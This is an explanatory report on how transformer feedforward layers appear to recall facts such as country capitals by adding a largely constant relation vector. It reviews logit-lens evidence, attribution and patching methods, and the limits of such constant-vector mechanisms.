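# How feedforward layers in transformers recall facts by adding a relation vector

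## Background: how a transformer builds its next-token prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Given "The capital of Poland is", a good model puts a high probability on "Warsaw". The answer is not in the prompt, so it must come from the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Researchers call this factual recall. It is a common test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which computations a trained network performs.

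Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) propose a surprisingly simple mechanism in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, and found that its internal state often represents the country first, then shifts to the capital after certain layers add a relation vector, which is nearly the same for every country. Following the Polish prompt through the network helps show how this works and how researchers can detect it.

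### From the prompt to a probability

The models in this report are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict what comes next. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. It splits "The capital of Poland is" into five tokens, one for each word. An embedding matrix then supplies a vector for each token. The largest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers, according to nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020).

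From there on, each of the five positions has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer changes it by addition. A layer has two parts, attention and a feedforward layer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at one position as

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where x(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is the attention output, m(l) is the feedforward output and x(0) is the embedding. Nothing in this formula overwrites anything. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress, whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

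Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. At the position of "is", a head computes a weight for every position up to and including that one, and the weights sum to one. It takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, passes it through a learned linear map, and adds the result to the stream at "is". A mask keeps later tokens from influencing earlier ones. The vector at "Poland" can therefore reflect the preceding words "The capital of", but in a prompt such as "Poland has its capital in", the network would have to compute that vector without any information about which fact is needed.

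A feedforward layer (also called an FFN or MLP) transforms each position separately. Without constant terms, its output is m = W₂ σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Knittel and Pfister (2026) describe this formula neuron by neuron in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*. The layer takes the dot product of each row of W₁ with the incoming vector x, σ turns the result into an activation, and the activation scales the corresponding column of W₂. The output is the sum of the scaled columns. The columns are the same for every prompt, so the prompt affects only how much of each column the layer adds.

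In GPT-2, the feedforward layer receives x(l−1) + a(l), so it can use the attention output from the same layer. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model also used in this research, computes both the attention and feedforward outputs from x(l−1), so its feedforward layers can use attention output only from earlier layers.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, turns the residual stream at "is" into one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If the logit of "Warsaw" is 2 higher than that of "Berlin", "Warsaw" gets about 7.4 times the probability.

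Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. It comes before each attention and feedforward layer and again before the unembedding. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) explains that everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights, which leaves only dividing the whole vector by a single number, n.

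### Why a logit splits into parts

The final residual stream is a sum, and the unembedding is linear, so the logit is a sum as well. Let u be the unembedding row for "Warsaw" in a model with L layers. Apart from a constant,

logit(Warsaw) = [u·x(0) + u·a(1) + u·m(1) + … + u·a(L) + u·m(L)] / n

Each term belongs to one component, and a researcher can compute it separately. The attention terms split further by head, and the feedforward terms by neuron.

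In an invented case with n = 1, an attention layer contributes 1 to "Warsaw" and 3 to "Poland", and a later feedforward layer contributes 4 to "Warsaw" and −1 to "Poland". "Warsaw" ends up ahead, 5 to 2, although attention alone would have put "Poland" first. This is roughly the pattern this report examines. Because n depends on every component, this split into contributions is exact only if n is held at the value it had in that particular run.

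### The parts of a fact

Researchers break a fact into a subject (Poland), a relation (capital of) and an attribute (Warsaw). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to produce the attribute. The next-token prediction forms at the last token of the prompt, "is", which is called the final position.

Researchers usually keep only prompts that the model gets right, so their findings describe successful recall and provide little information about errors. Geva and colleagues required the attribute to be the top prediction, while Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, accepted it anywhere in the top ten.

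Many attributes also span several tokens, and in those cases the experiments usually score only the first token, such as "Wash" for "Washington". There is some justification for this. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tracked answers of two and three tokens through the layers and found that the first token emerged in a later layer than the rest.

### Reading the stream before the end

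The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, say the twelfth, to show which tokens score highest at that point. This is equivalent to setting the output of all remaining layers to zero. Nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT*. Some papers call it early decoding and say that it describes a vector in vocabulary space. Merullo and colleagues applied it at every layer and saw the prediction change from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

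The lens's best-known problem is in early layers. Training fits the unembedding to the last layer's vectors, and earlier layers may encode the same information along different directions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on several other model families. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. At the final position of our prompt, the input token is "is", so this failure would not produce "Poland". The paper's tuned lens learns a separate linear correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction.

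Even with a better lens, the early layers are uninformative. Using the tuned lens on Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the top token after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens in over 75% of cases, compared with 33% for the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early candidates. Gupta and colleagues interpret the candidates as statistical guesses by the model, but they may come partly from the tuned lens itself. Because it is trained to match the final predictions, it would favor common words whenever the vector contains little information about them.

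The newest refinement is the Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). It replaces the remaining layers with their average linear effect over a thousand prompts. Its readings are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and it may not improve on the plain logit lens for GPT-2. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* (2026), a small test by a self-described beginner, found the plain logit lens better at every layer of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium. This evidence is weak, but it fits with what Belrose and colleagues found and is mildly reassuring about results that rest on GPT-2.

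No lens can show which information the network uses, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the logit lens correlational. Even if the lens shows that "Poland" is decodable at some layer, later layers might ignore it. *PatchLens* (2026) also points out that information later layers depend on may never appear among the top tokens.

To average lens readings over many prompts, papers often use the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the token's place in the ranking. A token in first place scores 1, and one in tenth place scores 0.1. The score changes a lot near the top of the ranking but very little elsewhere, so a climb from 5,000th place to 50th adds only about 0.02. The same average can also come from very different results. An average of one third could come from an answer that ranks third on every prompt, or from one that ranks first on a third of the prompts and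 very low on the rest. Common tokens can also rank high regardless of the prompt.

### Crediting a single component

Direct logit attribution takes one term from the sum above, such as u·m(19)/n, and treats it as that component's contribution to the logit. It needs little compute and measures how far the component's output, by itself, pushes the prediction toward "Warsaw". It leaves out the component's effects through later layers.

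Direct logit attribution can also credit a component for output that later components cancel. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head in the first layer of a four-layer model whose output later heads almost entirely cancel. On a prompt ending "either on the top or on the", attribution credited this head with raising the score of "bottom" relative to "top". The credit stayed the same when they gave the head unrelated text, so the head's apparent effect cannot have depended on the prompt.

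Layer normalisation distorts the sizes of the effects that attribution estimates. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared attribution with the true direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small and found an average discrepancy of about 49% of that effect. In a version of the model without layer normalisation, the discrepancy was zero. The problem may be less serious than the 49% figure suggests, because when *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked attribution against direct interventions for neurons in a GPT-2 feedforward layer, the two differed only in magnitude. Attribution is probably more reliable for identifying which components matter than for measuring how much they matter.

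### Changing the computation

Activation patching tests which activations cause a model's output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and then observing the output. For example, one could save a feedforward layer's output on "The capital of China is" and insert it into the run on "The capital of Poland is". The prediction should shift toward "Beijing" if the layer's output encodes the fact itself, but should stay "Warsaw" if it encodes only something like "capital of".

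The main worry is that the hybrid state may be one the network never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods produce such states, some harmless and some not. An intervention can even produce the expected answer through a pathway that is dormant in normal runs, although *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes a dispute over how common this is.

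*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves a further limit for idealised cases: patching one place at a time cannot detect some interactions between components. This matters when attention and feedforward layers produce an answer jointly.

Ablation removes a component's output by replacing it with zeros, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated prompt. If the prediction gets worse, the network was relying on the component in some way, perhaps only because later layers needed its output to compute their own.

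A small effect is harder to interpret, because later components may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, removing a layer reduced the leading token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though a removal can also disrupt later layers. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and late feedforward layers, which had been lowering the leading token's logit, lowered it less.

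Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads on ordinary text. In their worked example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because the rest of the network makes up 0.3. They attribute possibly 30% of the repair to normalisation. Removing an output tends to shrink the residual stream and with it the divisor n, so every remaining contribution grows even if no other component takes over. The repair is partial and varies greatly between prompts, so there is no standard correction to apply.

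### An older kind of vector arithmetic

The idea of finding a country's capital by adding a vector is older than transformers. Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, gives each word one fixed vector. Paris minus France plus Poland gives a vector close to the one for Warsaw. The difference Paris minus France is an analogy offset. Merullo and colleagues refer to word2vec in the title of their paper. The evidence on word analogies is more mixed than this example suggests.

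In word2vec, a person picks the words and subtracts their vectors, but a transformer gets from its representation of Poland to Warsaw on its own, as dozens of layers add to its residual stream. What does the model add to make this change, and which components add it?

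## What a constant vector added by a feedforward layer can compute

Written out neuron by neuron, a feedforward layer's output is

m(x) = a₁(x)v₁ + a₂(x)v₂ + … + aₖ(x)vₖ

where vᵢ is the i-th column of W₂, aᵢ(x) is the activation that scales it, and k is the number of neurons, 4,096 in each layer of GPT-2 Medium. Can a sum like this turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" if it comes out the same for every country? That depends on what the stored vectors do to token scores, and on what the residual stream already contains.

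### Reading the stored vectors as tokens

The idea that these vectors have readable meanings goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). In it, each row of W₁ is a key and the matching column of W₂ is a value, as in a memory that returns a stored value when the input matches its key.

Researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they retrieved the 25 training passages, each cut off at some word, that activated it most strongly. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the passages for every key, and 3.6 on average. These patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages. In the lower layers the passages mostly shared wording, often just the last word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a meaning. One key in the tenth layer responded to statements that someone or something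 is part of a group, whoever the subject was, which is the kind of key a layer would need to add a relation vector.

The evidence on values was weaker. The team multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the top token matched the next word in the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The match rate was close to zero in the first ten layers and reached 3.5% in the upper ones. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but most values clearly do not store a single next word. A single value also does not usually determine the output. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value.

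In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested a weaker claim, that a value's highest-scoring tokens have something in common. Annotators examined the top 30 tokens of ten random values per layer, in the same Wikipedia model and in GPT-2 Small, and counted any pattern that covered at least four tokens. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 36.7% and 16%. One GPT-2 value gave high scores to "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". A vector for "capital of" would have to raise the scores of a class of tokens in roughly this way.

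The same paper also shows that a constant vector can raise a class of tokens in practice. The team picked ten values whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank" and fixed their coefficients at 3, so that together they added the same vector on every input. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations, the share of toxic outputs fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose modestly from 21.7 to 25.3.

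Whole outputs were much harder to interpret than single values. Excluding punctuation and very common words, only 19.7% of an output's top tokens fitted a pattern in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2, which is below the figure for random vectors. A relation vector is a whole output, so the results on single values give little reason to expect its top tokens to be a list of capitals, and researchers have to check this directly.

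Feedforward layers in newer models still output a weighted sum of value vectors, but interpreting each vector by the tokens it promotes is harder. Llama and Gemma use gated layers, in which two dot products determine each vector's coefficient. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives this coefficient as Swish(x_gate)·x_in, where Swish is a smooth nonlinearity. The second factor can be negative, so the same vector can promote a group of tokens on one prompt and suppress it on another.

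*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares feedforward neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that researchers train to break activations into simpler parts. One test measures how well one can predict a property such as sentiment from a few activations. In Gemma-2-2B, the original neurons scored 0.827, close to the autoencoder's 0.846. But a model with random weights scored 0.798, so I would not rely much on this test.

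*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) raises a more serious problem, which is that most neurons mix several concepts. Its method splits a neuron's vector into directions that each score a small set of tokens highly. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B were then asked to describe the vector in words. Removing one direction made its tokens 87% to 90% less common in the resulting text, while removing a different direction made them slightly more common. A simpler method, which repeatedly lists a vector's top tokens and masks them, did no better than chance in the paper's tests on Gemma-2.

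An active neuron adds all of these directions at once. A neuron that raises the scores of capitals therefore probably raises those of some unrelated tokens too, and raising only capitals would require many neurons whose side effects roughly cancel. This is at least possible because the layer's output is a sum of many terms. In the 2022 experiments by Geva and colleagues, the ten largest terms typically made up only about 5% of the total.

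### A trivial claim and a substantive one

Merullo and colleagues claim that the vector a feedforward layer adds to recall a capital hardly varies with the country. This is a stronger claim than "the model recalls capitals by adding a vector", which is true of every transformer because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. The weaker claim would hold even if a layer stored each capital separately and added a completely different vector for each country.

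To state this exactly, fix a layer and a prompt template, and let m(s) be the layer's output at the final position for subject s. Then

m(s) = o + r(s)

where o is the mean of m(s) over all subjects and r(s) is whatever is left for that subject. The substantive claim is that o does the work, so the model would still answer correctly without r(s).

The remainders sum to zero, so the average squared length of m(s) equals the squared length of o plus the average squared length of r(s). If o has length 3 and the remainders have an average squared length of 1, the constant part accounts for nine tenths of the total. With few subjects, this calculation overstates the constant part because averaging does not fully remove the remainders. The average dot product between outputs for different subjects estimates the squared length of o without that bias.

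The layer's output can be largely constant across prompts about capitals because the layer adds much the same vector on every prompt, whatever the topic. Subtracting its mean output on prompts about other relations corrects for this, and only the remainder should be called a relation vector.

Length is also a poor measure of effect on the model's answer. The remainder might hold a tenth of the squared length and still contain the entire preference for Warsaw over Beijing. A researcher can check this by subtracting Beijing's unembedding row from Warsaw's and computing the dot product of the result with o and with r(Poland) separately. The most direct test is to replace m(Poland) with a mean over other countries and see whether the model still answers "Warsaw". Merullo and colleagues instead reused the output from a single prompt, which contains one subject's remainder as well as o.

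Knittel and Pfister use a related measure across whole models. For each neuron, they rank the earlier components by how much their contribution varies between inputs, keep the most variable ones and replace the rest with their averages. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, keeping a small subset closely preserved the neuron's activation. Much of a neuron's input can apparently be held constant with little effect on its activation, although these averages come from general text and not from prompts about one relation.

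A feedforward layer can output the same vector even when its activations differ. In GPT-2 Medium, each layer combines 4,096 neurons into a vector of 1,024 numbers, so different activation patterns can produce the same sum. This is a reason to treat the layer as a unit. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), some researchers already do this by treating the full pattern of activations as one key and W₂ as the map from that key to a value.

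### Which token wins

Let x be the residual stream just before the layer, and let u_v be the unembedding row for token v. If the layer adds exactly o and nothing happens afterwards, the answer y wins when

u_y·x + u_y·o > u_v·x + u_v·o for every other token v.

To rank y above v, o must raise y's score relative to v's by more than any lead v has in x. Since o is the same for every subject, this relative increase is too. So o can put capitals above countries, but it cannot by itself put Warsaw first for Poland and Beijing first for China. If o raises all capitals equally, Warsaw must already score higher than every other capital in x when the subject is Poland.

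A made-up model with four tokens and four dimensions illustrates this. Its coordinates represent, in order, a connection with Poland, a connection with China, being a capital and being a country. The residual stream is x = (1, 0, 0, 1), and the layer adds o = (0, 0, 1, −1).

| Token | Unembedding row | Score from x | Score from o | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
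| China | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warsaw | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| Beijing | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | +1 | 1 |

"Poland" has the highest score before the addition, and "Warsaw" has the highest score after it. On its own, o scores the two capitals equally. For China, x is (0, 1, 0, 1), and adding the same o gives Beijing 2 and Warsaw 1. The same o works for both countries because x already scores the right capital one point higher than the wrong one. The selection condition doesn't determine whether a trained model gets this lead from a general pattern or learns it separately for each country.

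The vector o = (0, 0, 2, 0) gives the same probabilities without lowering the countries' scores, because the totals become 2, 1, 3 and 2, each exactly 1 higher than in the table.

A well-known claim in the 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues is that feedforward layers work mainly by promoting tokens, not by eliminating them. In GPT-2 Medium, the ten strongest terms gave an average score of 1.3 to tokens that were rising to first place and would stay there, and only 0.1 to tokens that were losing first place. The gap between these averages is informative, but the second average being near zero is less so, because adding the same amount to every token's score would change that average without changing any prediction.

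The clearest measurement of a constant shift acting on a whole class comes from research on forgetting. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on invented biographies. For each question, such as a person's hometown, they split the possible answers into two groups, and one set of people had answers only from the first group. When they trained the model further on new people whose answers all came from the second group, its recall of facts about the original set collapsed.

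The team then split the change in each old fact's logits into a common part, averaged over all facts about the same attribute, and a remainder. When they subtracted the common part, the model recalled the old facts almost perfectly. Keeping only the common part still made recall collapse, though less severely. So the common part moved predictions from one group of answers to the other while leaving the order within each group mostly intact. In a simplified version of the model, most old facts still ranked the correct answer first within its own group even when recall was lowest.

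Training produced this shift by changing the weights of this attention-only transformer, which has no feedforward layers. The shift is therefore evidence for the vector arithmetic, but only indirect evidence that feedforward layers recall capitals by adding a vector.

### When x favours the wrong answer

Text about Australia mentions Sydney far more than Canberra, so x might well give the wrong city a higher score. Suppose Sydney scores 3 and Canberra scores 1. If o adds 4 to every city, Sydney is still ahead, 7 to 5, and making o larger does not change the order.

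If o raised the scores of national capitals more than those of other cities, it could move Canberra above Sydney. For example, if Canberra starts at 1 and Sydney at 3, adding 4 to Canberra and 1 to Sydney gives 5 and 4. But o would then encode which cities are capitals, which makes it look more like a compressed list than a general rule.

Even a list of this kind cannot correct opposite errors. Suppose x scores Vienna above Yerevan for Armenia, and Yerevan above Vienna for Austria. Any o that corrects the first error makes the second worse, because it shifts the difference between the two cities' scores by the same amount in both cases. Merullo and colleagues saw their vector produce "Vienna" for Armenia, but their result does not show whether x or the vector caused the error.

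For the same reason, a constant vector o cannot compute a relation that runs in both directions, such as "the opposite of", if x first has the subject as its top token, as in the Polish example. For the subject "hot", o must raise "cold" relative to "hot" by enough to make "cold" the top token, and for the subject "cold" it must do the reverse. No single vector can do both, however many dimensions the model has.

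### Many subjects with one answer

A constant vector could still work for the relation between countries and their official languages, even though many countries share a language. The argument that it could not comes from work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts stored as subject, relation and attribute. A model called TransE gives each entity and relation one vector and is trained to make the subject vector plus the relation vector equal the attribute vector.

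If Argentina + r = Spanish and Mexico + r = Spanish, then Argentina and Mexico must have the same vector. A similar problem arises when one subject has several attributes. *Knowledge Representation Learning* (2018) gives the example of United States presidents, where TransE pushes Barack Obama and George W. Bush toward the same vector. According to the textbook *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), TransE does well on one-to-one relations but has trouble with the rest, which are a large proportion of all relations.

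The argument is valid if x + o must equal a particular vector, but a language model only has to score the right token highest. Suppose x for Argentina scores "Argentina" 4, "Spanish" 2 and "French" 0, while x for Mexico scores "Mexico" 5, "Spanish" 3 and "French" 1. Suppose also that adding o raises each language's score by 2 and lowers each country's by 2. For Argentina, "Spanish" then scores 4 and the other two tokens score 2; for Mexico, the scores are 5 and 3. The same o gives the right answer for both countries, even though the two sums are different vectors.

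The vectors for which "Spanish" scores highest fill a region, and adding one constant vector can move many different starting points into it. For knowledge graphs, *Knowlege Graph Embedding by Flexible Translation* (2015) requires the sum of subject and relation to match the attribute only in direction, not in length, and even this small relaxation lets several subjects with different vectors share one attribute.

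Merullo and colleagues found that their mechanism appears only in one-to-one relations. They tested six more tasks on GPT-2 Medium. In the three that were not one-to-one, the subject never became prominent in the logit lens. The model still answered well on two of those three, with 73.2% accuracy when matching names to nationalities, a many-to-one relation, and 71.2% when matching countries to official languages.

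The difference from capitals seems real, but the geometry of translation does not explain it. A one-to-one relation did not guarantee the pattern either, because noun plurals showed it only some of the time. A constant vector is still possible even if the person's name is never the top token, because the selection condition only requires the right nationality to be ahead of other nationalities in x. Chughtai and colleagues found feedforward layers boosting whole classes of attributes for many-to-one relations too, including the country a landmark is in.

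### What normalisation and later layers change

If we ignore its learned shift, the final normalisation changes how confident the prediction is but not which token scores highest, so the selection condition still holds.

Suppose the model in the four-token example divides x + o by its root mean square before the unembedding. "Warsaw" then gets about 4.1 times the probability of "Beijing". If o is ten times as large, "Warsaw" still leads by one point before the division, but the larger divisor shrinks that lead, and "Warsaw" gets only 1.16 times the probability of "Beijing". When the constant vector is too large, the division leaves little of the information that separates one subject from another. Palit and colleagues describe the same effect in their simplified model, where a growing common shift scales down the part of each state that encodes the fact's own answer.

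Normalisation also changes some of the tokens read from individual values. When Geva and colleagues applied it to GPT-2's values in their 2022 paper, the top 30 tokens with and without normalisation overlapped by 64.5% on average.

The selection condition describes a prediction read off immediately after the addition, but later layers can change that prediction. If the layer is the nineteenth of 24, five more layers receive x + o and can undo some of the addition's effect. Lv and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* that the final layer consistently suppresses the correct prediction in models from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

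Later layers can also respond to the combination of a country and a relation, which a constant vector cannot do. For example, a neuron in the next feedforward layer could receive 1 if the stream represents Australia and 1 if it contains the "capital of" vector, and become active only when the total exceeds 1.5. Because it needs both inputs, its output can raise the score of "Canberra" without affecting the answers for other countries. "Canberra" would then overtake "Sydney" while the first layer still added the same vector for every country, but the answer would come from a neuron that stores a fact about Australia.

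## From subject to answer across the layers

Adding a constant vector can turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" only if the residual stream already contains information about Poland. Merullo and colleagues looked for this information in GPT-2 Medium by applying the logit lens after each of its 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23.

### The Poland prompt, layer by layer

The main prompt is one-shot, meaning that it contains one solved example. The example is a question about the capital of Somalia with the answer "Mogadishu", and it is followed by a question about the capital of Poland. The lens shows only nonsense in layers 0 to 11, and at layer 14 the top token is "St", which has no obvious connection to the question. "Poland" becomes the top token at layer 15, and "Warsaw" replaces it at layer 19 and stays there through the final layer.

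Merullo and colleagues divide this sequence into three stages. In argument formation, the subject becomes the top token. In function application, the attribute replaces it. In saturation, the top token no longer changes. The names come from an analogy with a function, get_capital(x), that takes a country as its argument. The lens readings show only the order in which the tokens appear.

In layer 19, "Poland" is still the top token after the attention output, and "Warsaw" is the top token after the feedforward output. This is why Merullo and colleagues credit the feedforward layer with applying the function.

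Two variants of the prompt give different sequences. One states the capitals of Somalia and Poland before asking the same questions, and the other drops the solved example.

| Layer | One solved example | Answer stated in the prompt | No example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | St | St | The |
| 15 | Poland | St | The |
| 16–17 | Poland | Warsaw | The |
| 18 | Poland | Warsaw | Poland |
| 19–22 | Warsaw | Warsaw | Poland |
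| 23 | Warsaw | Warsaw | The |

When the prompt states the answer, "Poland" never becomes the top prediction. The same holds on average across the capitals dataset, so GPT-2 Medium doesn't use argument formation for every question about a capital. It seems to use it when the answer has to come from its parameters.

When the prompt has no example, GPT-2 Medium answers with a full sentence, "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", so the next token is "The". The lens already shows "The" at layer 9, but "Poland" replaces it for five layers before "The" returns at the last layer. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the model goes through argument formation even when it is not about to name the capital. The model may instead be carrying "Poland" forward because the sentence will need it three tokens later.

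### The X shape

To test the pattern beyond single prompts, Merullo and colleagues ran three tasks:

- **Capitals:** 248 countries and territories.
- **Past tense:** 1,567 verbs, after they removed those whose present and past forms begin with the same token, which the lens could not tell apart.
- **Coloured objects:** 200 prompts that list objects and ask for the colour of one. The solved example has a capital letter, so the model has to turn "brown" into "Brown", and the analysis covers only this last step.

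Only the first task involves facts about the world. The other two concern word forms, so the evidence that factual recall works this way comes mostly from the task about capitals.

For each task they plotted the average reciprocal rank of the subject and of the answer at every layer, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. The subject's curve rises and then falls while the answer's curve rises, so they form an X. Most of the models they tested show this pattern, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters, through three larger GPT-2 models and GPT-J, to BLOOM with 176 billion.

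The shift from subject to answer is clearer in models with more layers. Merullo and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they read the residual stream only after each feedforward layer. If attention brings in the subject and the feedforward part of the same layer replaces it, their readings miss the subject. With more layers, both steps are less likely to happen in the same one.

The X may also make the switch look more sudden than it is. Suppose the logit for "Poland" minus the logit for "Warsaw" is 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 after five successive layers. The difference falls by the same amount at each step, but the top token changes only once, at the fourth layer. Merullo and colleagues describe the switch as abrupt, but report that the logit difference between subject and answer changes gradually. They think several feedforward layers in a row probably make similar updates.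 On this view, the answer overtakes the subject at layer 19, but neighbouring layers also contribute to the change.

### Where the switch happens

Merullo and colleagues place the switch about two thirds of the way through the network in models of very different sizes. This is a loose average, and in the Poland example the switch comes in the twentieth of 24 layers, five sixths of the way through.

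Lv and colleagues repeated the measurement with 15 countries and 15 zero-shot templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", but plotted probabilities instead of ranks. In GPT-2 Medium, the capital first became more probable than the country at layer 15, the sixteenth of 24. In GPT-2 Small, this happened only at layer 10, the eleventh of 12.

The crossing point can be misleading. In GPT-2 Large, the capital's probability edged ahead of the country's at layer 22 of 36, but the two stayed close until layer 27, where the country's probability fell sharply. Lv and colleagues place function application at layer 27 because the constant part of that layer's feedforward output pointed most clearly from the country toward the capital. They recommend looking for the layers where the two probabilities separate, not just where they first cross.

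The country's probability also depends on the wording of the prompt. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, it could reach 50% with "the capital of X is" but was about 5% with "X's capital is", where the top token on almost every prompt was "located". The capital still overtook the country at layer 10, and adding a solved example removed the difference between the two wordings. Requiring the subject to be the top token is therefore probably too strict a test for argument formation, because the country can be present, and the capital can later overtake it, even when an unrelated word ranks first.

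### Does the prediction stop changing?

The third stage, saturation, has held up less well. Merullo and colleagues write that the model stops updating the representation once it has found the answer. Lv and colleagues plotted the capital's probability and found that it falls at the end of the network. The drop is smaller when the prompt contains solved examples, but it occurs with zero, one or two of them, so the one-shot format does not explain the disagreement.

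The fall in probability doesn't necessarily change the token's rank. If "Warsaw" drops from 40% to 6% and no other token exceeds 5%, its reciprocal rank stays at 1. This is consistent with saturation in the narrow sense that the top token stays the same, but it contradicts the claim that the model stops updating.

Lv and colleagues trace the fall in GPT-2 Small to the last layer's attention heads and feedforward layer. Most of the heads attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, whatever the prompt is about. From that position, many of them write frequent tokens such as "and", "a" and the full stop into the final position, which dilutes the capital's score. The feedforward layer adds a roughly constant vector that, on their account, pushes the residual stream toward an average token. They define the average token as the mean of all unembedding rows, weighted by how often each token occurs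 in the training text.

They tested the account by removing both effects. First they restricted the heads to attending only to the final position, and then they also subtracted the constant part of the feedforward output. The capital's average probability changed as follows on zero-shot prompts:

| Change to the last layer | After attention | After the feedforward layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.41% | 5.53% |
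| Heads restricted | 31.68% | 15.51% |
| Heads restricted and constant part subtracted | 31.68% | 25.93% |

The final output rose from 5.53% to 25.93%, with each step adding about ten percentage points. The last column contains the model's actual output probabilities, so the suppression cannot be an artefact of reading the stream early.

The average-token part of the explanation is weaker. Lv and colleagues tested it only on GPT-2 models, since they lacked the training text of the others, and they call it anecdotal. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, they projected the constant vector onto the plane that contains the unembedding row for the capital and the average token. The projection's cosine similarity with the direction from the capital to the average was 0.976 in Medium and 0.661 in Large, where 1 would mean that the two point the same way. But in a plane, a random direction would reach at least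 0.661 about 27% of the time and at least 0.976 about 7% of the time. In GPT-2 Small, this similarity was relatively small, although the constant vector did resemble the average token itself.

Lv and colleagues call the suppression a universal mechanism against overconfidence, which would limit the model's loss when a confident answer is wrong. Their results on Llama-2-7B only partly support this, because the last feedforward layer suppresses the capital there too, but the attention heads in the same layer promote it. The suppression may also be reasonable, because many sentences that begin "As we all know, the capital of Poland is" do not continue with "Warsaw", and a good model should give some probability to "a" or "not".

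Other work, including the Chinchilla experiments by McGrath and colleagues, also finds that late layers adjust confidence. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) studied several open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They found a phase in the later layers that changes the model's confidence after it has settled on an answer. They also found a few directions in the residual stream along which a small change made confidence match accuracy better without reducing accuracy. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the logit lens to locate where models suppress the correct answer when counting characters, so the late adjustment may sometimes do harm.

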